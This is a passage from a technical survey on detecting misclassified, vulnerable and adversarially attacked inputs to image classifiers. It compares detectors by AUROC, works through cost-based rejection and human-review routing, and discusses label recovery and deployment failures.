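| Carlini–Wagner | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
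| None (clean image) | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.919 |
| Random noise | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.878 |

On CIFAR-10, misclassified clean inputs were harder to detect than four of the five attacks, but easier than the version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary. On SVHN, they were as hard to detect as that version of BIM. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack had the lowest detection score. Whether attacks are easier to detect than misclassified clean inputs therefore depends on the attack.

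This comparison is fairer than most, because the network is the same for every cause of error on a given dataset and the negatives are always correctly classified images. But Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each cause, so a single detector might not do as well on all seven causes.

The samples of clean errors are also small. The MNIST network made about 311 errors, and a fifth of them went into the test set. With about 62 errors and the same number of correctly classified images, an AUROC of 0.933 has a standard error of about 0.024. The MNIST results for clean errors and the Carlini–Wagner attack are therefore too close to rank.

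Lust and Condurache compare GraN with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). GraN was better at detecting errors on clean inputs for CIFAR-10 (0.893 against 0.873) and SVHN, but not for MNIST. Their results don't include maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest score, so they don't show whether GraN's extra calculation improves on it.

### Why AUROCs from different papers can't rank the tasks

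On CIFAR-10, the logit margin has an AUROC of 0.977 for vulnerable inputs with PA20, and MSP had an AUROC of 0.93 for errors in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests. These results don't show that errors are harder to detect, because the classifiers are different and so is the best AUROC that any detector could reach.

An AUROC of 1 is always possible in principle for detecting vulnerable inputs, because the input margin separates them perfectly from the rest, but it may not be possible for detecting errors. Suppose predictions are certain to be right on three quarters of inputs and have an 80% chance of being right on the rest, with nothing in those inputs to show which predictions will be wrong. All the errors then fall in the uncertain quarter, as do 20 of every 95 correct predictions. The best possible detector would have an AUROC of only 0.895, because it could do no better than guess within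 that quarter.

Changing ε can change the AUROC even when the network and the score stay the same. Suppose four inputs have input margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and logit margins of 2, 1, 3 and 4. At ε = 2.5, the first two inputs are vulnerable and have the two lowest logit margins, so AUROC is 1. At ε = 1.5, only the first input is vulnerable, and one of the three robust inputs has a lower logit margin, so AUROC is 0.67.

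How hard adversarial examples seem to detect also depends on which attack the experimenter chooses. The detectors that Lapid and colleagues first trained were perfect against fixed PGD attacks but worse than chance against detector-aware ones, so attack detection would look like the easiest of the three tasks in the first case and the hardest in the second.

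## Combining the detectors and acting on their flags

An operator deploying these detectors has to decide which failure to guard against first, which checks to run on every input, and how to handle flagged inputs.

### Which failure costs most

PA20, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, misclassifies 1,139 of 10,000 test images and classifies at least 2,757 correctly but vulnerably. An error does harm immediately, whereas a vulnerable decision does harm only if something changes the input. If every wrong decision is equally harmful, those 2,757 images do more total harm than the errors only if attackers succeed on more than 41% of them. Detecting errors should therefore come first in a system that few people have a reason to attack. Detecting vulnerable decisions may come first where one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, as in a system that approves payments.

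Costs also determine how readily a system should reject inputs. Chow's rule, from 1970, rejects an input when its chance of error is at least d, the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) states the rule for two classes. If an error costs £50 and a person's review costs £2, d is 0.04, so a person should review every input with at least a 4% chance of error. This corresponds to an MSP threshold of 0.96 only if the network's probabilities are accurate. Otherwise, the operator has to find the right threshold on labelled data.

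### What to run, and what a flag should trigger

MSP and the logit margin need only the classifier's normal forward pass, so the system can compute both for every input. Attacks and verifiers take much longer, so it is better to run them only on flagged inputs.

Where attacks are a real threat, the attack detector has to run on every input. Running it only on inputs with a low logit margin would save computation, but it would miss images that an attacker has moved well past the decision boundary, because those have a high logit margin.

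| Reason for the flag | Useful next step | Limit of that step |
|---|---|---|
| Low MSP (probable error) | Ask a person, or a second classifier that makes different mistakes | A certificate can't replace this, because a wrong prediction can be stable |
| Low logit margin (probably vulnerable) | Run a stronger attack or a verifier | A failed attack isn't proof, and verifiers can't handle large networks |
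| Attack detector | Reject the input or ask a person, and keep a copy for investigation | If attacks are rare, most of these flags are false |

Human review resolves a vulnerability flag because the person's answer replaces the classifier's, even though the person can't tell by looking at an image how close it is to the decision boundary.

### A routing example

Suppose PA20 receives 10,000 inputs, of which 3,500 are vulnerable at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues report a logit margin threshold that gives 95% detection and 14.40% false positives. At that threshold, the detector would flag 3,325 vulnerable inputs and 936 robust ones, and miss 175 vulnerable ones. If the system rejected all 4,261 flagged inputs, it would answer only 57% of the time, so most operators would want a second step.

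Suppose a person's review costs one unit and settles the case, and a missed vulnerable input costs M units on average. M is usually much smaller than the cost of a wrong decision, because attackers never exploit most vulnerable inputs. If a wrong decision costs 5,000 units and attackers exploit one in 1,000 missed vulnerable inputs, M is 5.

Ngnawé and colleagues don't give the error rates needed to compare thresholds, so the next table uses estimates. The estimates come from a model in which the scores of vulnerable and robust inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, fitted to the published pair of rates. The model implies an AUROC of 0.972, close to the measured 0.977.

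| Vulnerable inputs caught | Inputs flagged | Missed | Total cost, M = 2 | Total cost, M = 5 | Total cost, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 700 | 4,402 | 6,502 | 17,002 |
| 90% | 3,650 | 350 | 4,350 | 5,400 | 10,650 |
| 95% | 4,261 | 175 | 4,611 | 5,136 | 7,761 |
| 99% | 5,750 | 35 | 5,820 | 5,925 | 6,450 |

The best of these four thresholds catches 90% of vulnerable inputs when M is 2, 95% when M is 5 and 99% when M is 20. Reviewing an input is worthwhile when the chance that it is vulnerable, multiplied by M, exceeds the cost of the review. If M is below 1, reviewing vulnerable inputs is never worthwhile.

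Adding a lower-cost check before human review changes the best threshold again. If the system attacks each flagged input at a cost of 0.1 units and sends only the confirmed cases to a person, a false flag costs 0.1 units instead of 1, so the system can tolerate more of them. With M at 5, the best threshold in the table moves from 95% to 99%, and the total cost falls from 5,136 to 4,215.

These averages apply if attackers choose their inputs at random. An attacker who can compute the logit margin and run attacks would instead pick from the missed inputs, which would raise M and favour a looser threshold.

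### Coupled confidence scores

An ordinary classifier misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so it hardly matters whether a system rejects attacks or errors. The choice does matter with a robust classifier. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still classify more than half of attacked images correctly. They therefore try to reject wrong answers, whatever the cause.

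Their method starts from the true-class probability, which ConfidNet also tries to estimate. If MSP is above 1/2, the true-class probability must be above 1/2 when the prediction is right and below 1/2 when it is wrong, because the wrong class has already taken more than half. Together, the two numbers separate right from wrong answers perfectly. To estimate the true-class probability, Pang and colleagues train a small extra network, A, alongside the classifier and compute a rectified confidence:

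R(x) = MSP(x) × A(x)

The ideal A is the true-class probability divided by MSP, which is 1 for a correct prediction. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and MSP exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above 1/2 for correct predictions and below 1/2 for wrong ones. For example, if ξ is 0.2, A can be off by up to 0.1 and MSP must exceed 0.556. If MSP is 0.60, a correct prediction has an A of at least 0.90 and an R of at least 0.54. For a wrong prediction, the true class has a probability of at most 0.40, so the ideal A is at most 0.67, A is at most 0.77 and R is at most 0.46.

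The theorem also holds for attacked inputs, but only where A stays accurate. Nobody can check whether A is right on a new input without knowing its true class, and an attacker can look for inputs on which A is wrong. The difficulty is therefore in training A to stay accurate under attack.

In practice the gain is small. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD and set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correct answers. Accuracy on the accepted images was 53.6% with no rejection, 57.2% with MSP and 58.4% with R. Rejecting by the actual true-class probability would have given 88.8%.

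With AutoAttack, rejection raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3%, but this is a much easier test. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so the detector only has to separate successful attacks from untouched images.

Pang and colleagues also ran attacks aimed at both the classifier and R. The ℓ2 change needed for success rose from 0.87 for an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack to 3.28 for the informed one. Both figures are a kind of average, and the median isn't reported.

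The informed attack counted as successful only if R exceeded its median on the training images. A deployed system would accept far lower values of R, so an attacker could probably evade it with a smaller change.

### Charging for rejections

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* proposes a loss that gives the largest penalties for rejecting barely altered images, since cameras and compression also cause slight changes. Suppose the penalty falls linearly from 1 for an untouched image to 0 for a change of 8/255. A system that starts rejecting altered versions of an image at 2/255 then incurs a penalty of 0.75, and one that starts at 6/255 incurs 0.25. Both would have the same robust accuracy with detection if neither accepted an image it misclassified.

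Shah and colleagues study which loss to minimise when training such a system, for linear classifiers with two classes. Let s be an input's distance from the boundary, negative on the wrong side. The system rejects inputs within ρ of the boundary, and an attacker can move an input by up to γ. Let d be the loss for a rejection. With ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, an input at s = 0.35 has a loss of 0.2, because the attacker can force a rejection. An input at s = −0.25 has a loss of 1, because the attacker can push it out of the rejection zone, where the system accepts it and misclassifies it.

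This cost changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, and training needs a smooth substitute. Shah and colleagues prove that no differentiable convex loss is suitable, which rules out the usual cross-entropy loss. When accepting and rejecting cost the same, a suitable loss would be lowest at two separate scores, one well inside the rejection zone and one well outside it. But a convex loss that is lowest at two scores is also lowest at every score between them, including those at the edge of the zone, where an attacker can decide whether the system accepts.

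They propose two non-convex losses, but the evidence for them is weak. The condition they check requires accepting an input as soon as one class has a probability above 1/2, whereas Chow's rule with d = 0.2 rejects inputs whose highest class probability is below 0.8. Their experiments use only artificial points in two dimensions. For one of the losses, the double sigmoid, every reported average cost is at least d, so rejecting every input would have done as well or better. Any proposed rejection rule should have to beat that baseline.

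### Recovering the original label

Rejection isn't always a safe response. A car that discards an altered stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the class that the image had before the attack:

1. Take an image that a detector has flagged as adversarial.
2. Compute the gradient and move the image in the direction that makes its predicted class less likely.
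3. Continue until the prediction changes, and return the new class.

In the one-dimensional example, this moves the adversarial input E from −0.03 to just above 0 and gives the correct answer, "plus". With more than two classes, the image may cross into a third class instead.

The next table shows how often the method recovered the right class on CIFAR-10. All the test images were successful attacks on images that the classifier had got right. In the last three columns, the attacker aimed for the class that the classifier had ranked second, third or fifth on the original image. The HopSkipJump attack uses only the predicted class.

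| Attack | Any wrong class | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.2% | 95.7% | 27.0% | 12.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| JSMA | 99.4% | 99.3% | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 99.7% | 93.9% | 86.3% |

The method works when the attack stops just past the boundary with the original class. It fails when another class lies between the adversarial input and the original class, which is common when FGSM takes one large step towards an unlikely class.

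Morimoto and colleagues also combined the method with Attack as Defense, the detector that counts attack steps. In one CIFAR-10 configuration, the combined system correctly classified 90.4% of attacked images, averaged over four attacks, but only 85.7% of clean ones. The detector wrongly flagged the other 14.3% of clean images, and the method then changed their predictions. If 100 inputs in a million were adversarial, the system would correct about 90 of them and wrongly change the class of about 143,000 clean inputs. At these rates, automatic recovery corrects more predictions than it makes wrong only if attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. When attacks are rarer, it is better to show the recovered class to a reviewer as a suggestion.

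None of the experiments uses an attacker who knows about the recovery step. Such an attacker could aim for a distant class, as in the last column, or use the recovery step to cause the misclassification. For example, moving input B from 0.04 to 0.01 leaves its prediction correct but brings it close enough to the boundary for the detector to flag it. The recovery step then pushes it across the boundary and returns the wrong class.

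### Failures in deployment

Ngnawé and colleagues warn against reading a vulnerability flag as a sign of an error, since a vulnerable input can lie on either side of the boundary. In the routing example, 743 of the 3,500 vulnerable inputs would be misclassified, along with 396 robust ones. If the detector treats right and wrong answers alike, only about 18% of its flags fall on errors, and 6.6% of the unflagged answers are still wrong. Reviewers would then agree with the classifier on about four flags in five, and may start to approve flagged inputs without checking them.

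Thresholds can also stop fitting the data, as when pixelated images raised the false positive rate of Yun and colleagues' detector from about 5% to 79%. The first sign is usually a change in the share of flagged inputs. In the routing example, 4,261 of every 10,000 inputs should be flagged, and chance alone should change that count by no more than about 150. But the total can stay the same while missed inputs and false alarms both increase, so the operator should also attack a random sample of unflagged inputs. About 3% of them should be vulnerable, and a higher share means that the threshold for flagging has become too strict. Recalibrating on recent inputs helps only if those inputs are free of attacks.

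Some classes or groups may have more inputs rejected than others. Ngnawé and colleagues found that robust networks are often more robust on some classes than on others, and that the logit margin reflects these differences when the network is margin-consistent. Suppose 60% of cats and 20% of lorries are vulnerable. With PA20's detection rates, a single threshold would flag 63% of cats and 31% of lorries, even though the detector works equally well on both. On a network with weak margin consistency, the correlation between the two margins also varies between classes, so the detector itself may be less reliable for some of them. An overall AUROC doesn't show either problem, so the operator needs the flag rate and both error rates for each class, and for each group when the decisions affect people. Separate thresholds can equalise the flag rates, but only by missing more of the vulnerable inputs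 in the less robust classes.

Finally, an attacker may try to make the system reject inputs. This takes a smaller change than forcing an error, because the attacker only has to bring the input close to the boundary. If a detector flags every input within ε of the boundary, an attacker with a budget of ε can trigger a flag on any input within 2ε of it. Such attacks can fill a review queue or deny service to particular users. They produce a burst of flags, often from a few senders, on images that reviewers find ordinary and correctly classified. Limits on each sender and a separate queue for suspicious sources contain the damage. Before deployment, the evaluator can measure the risk by running an attack designed only to trigger flags and reporting how many clean inputs it forces the system to reject.
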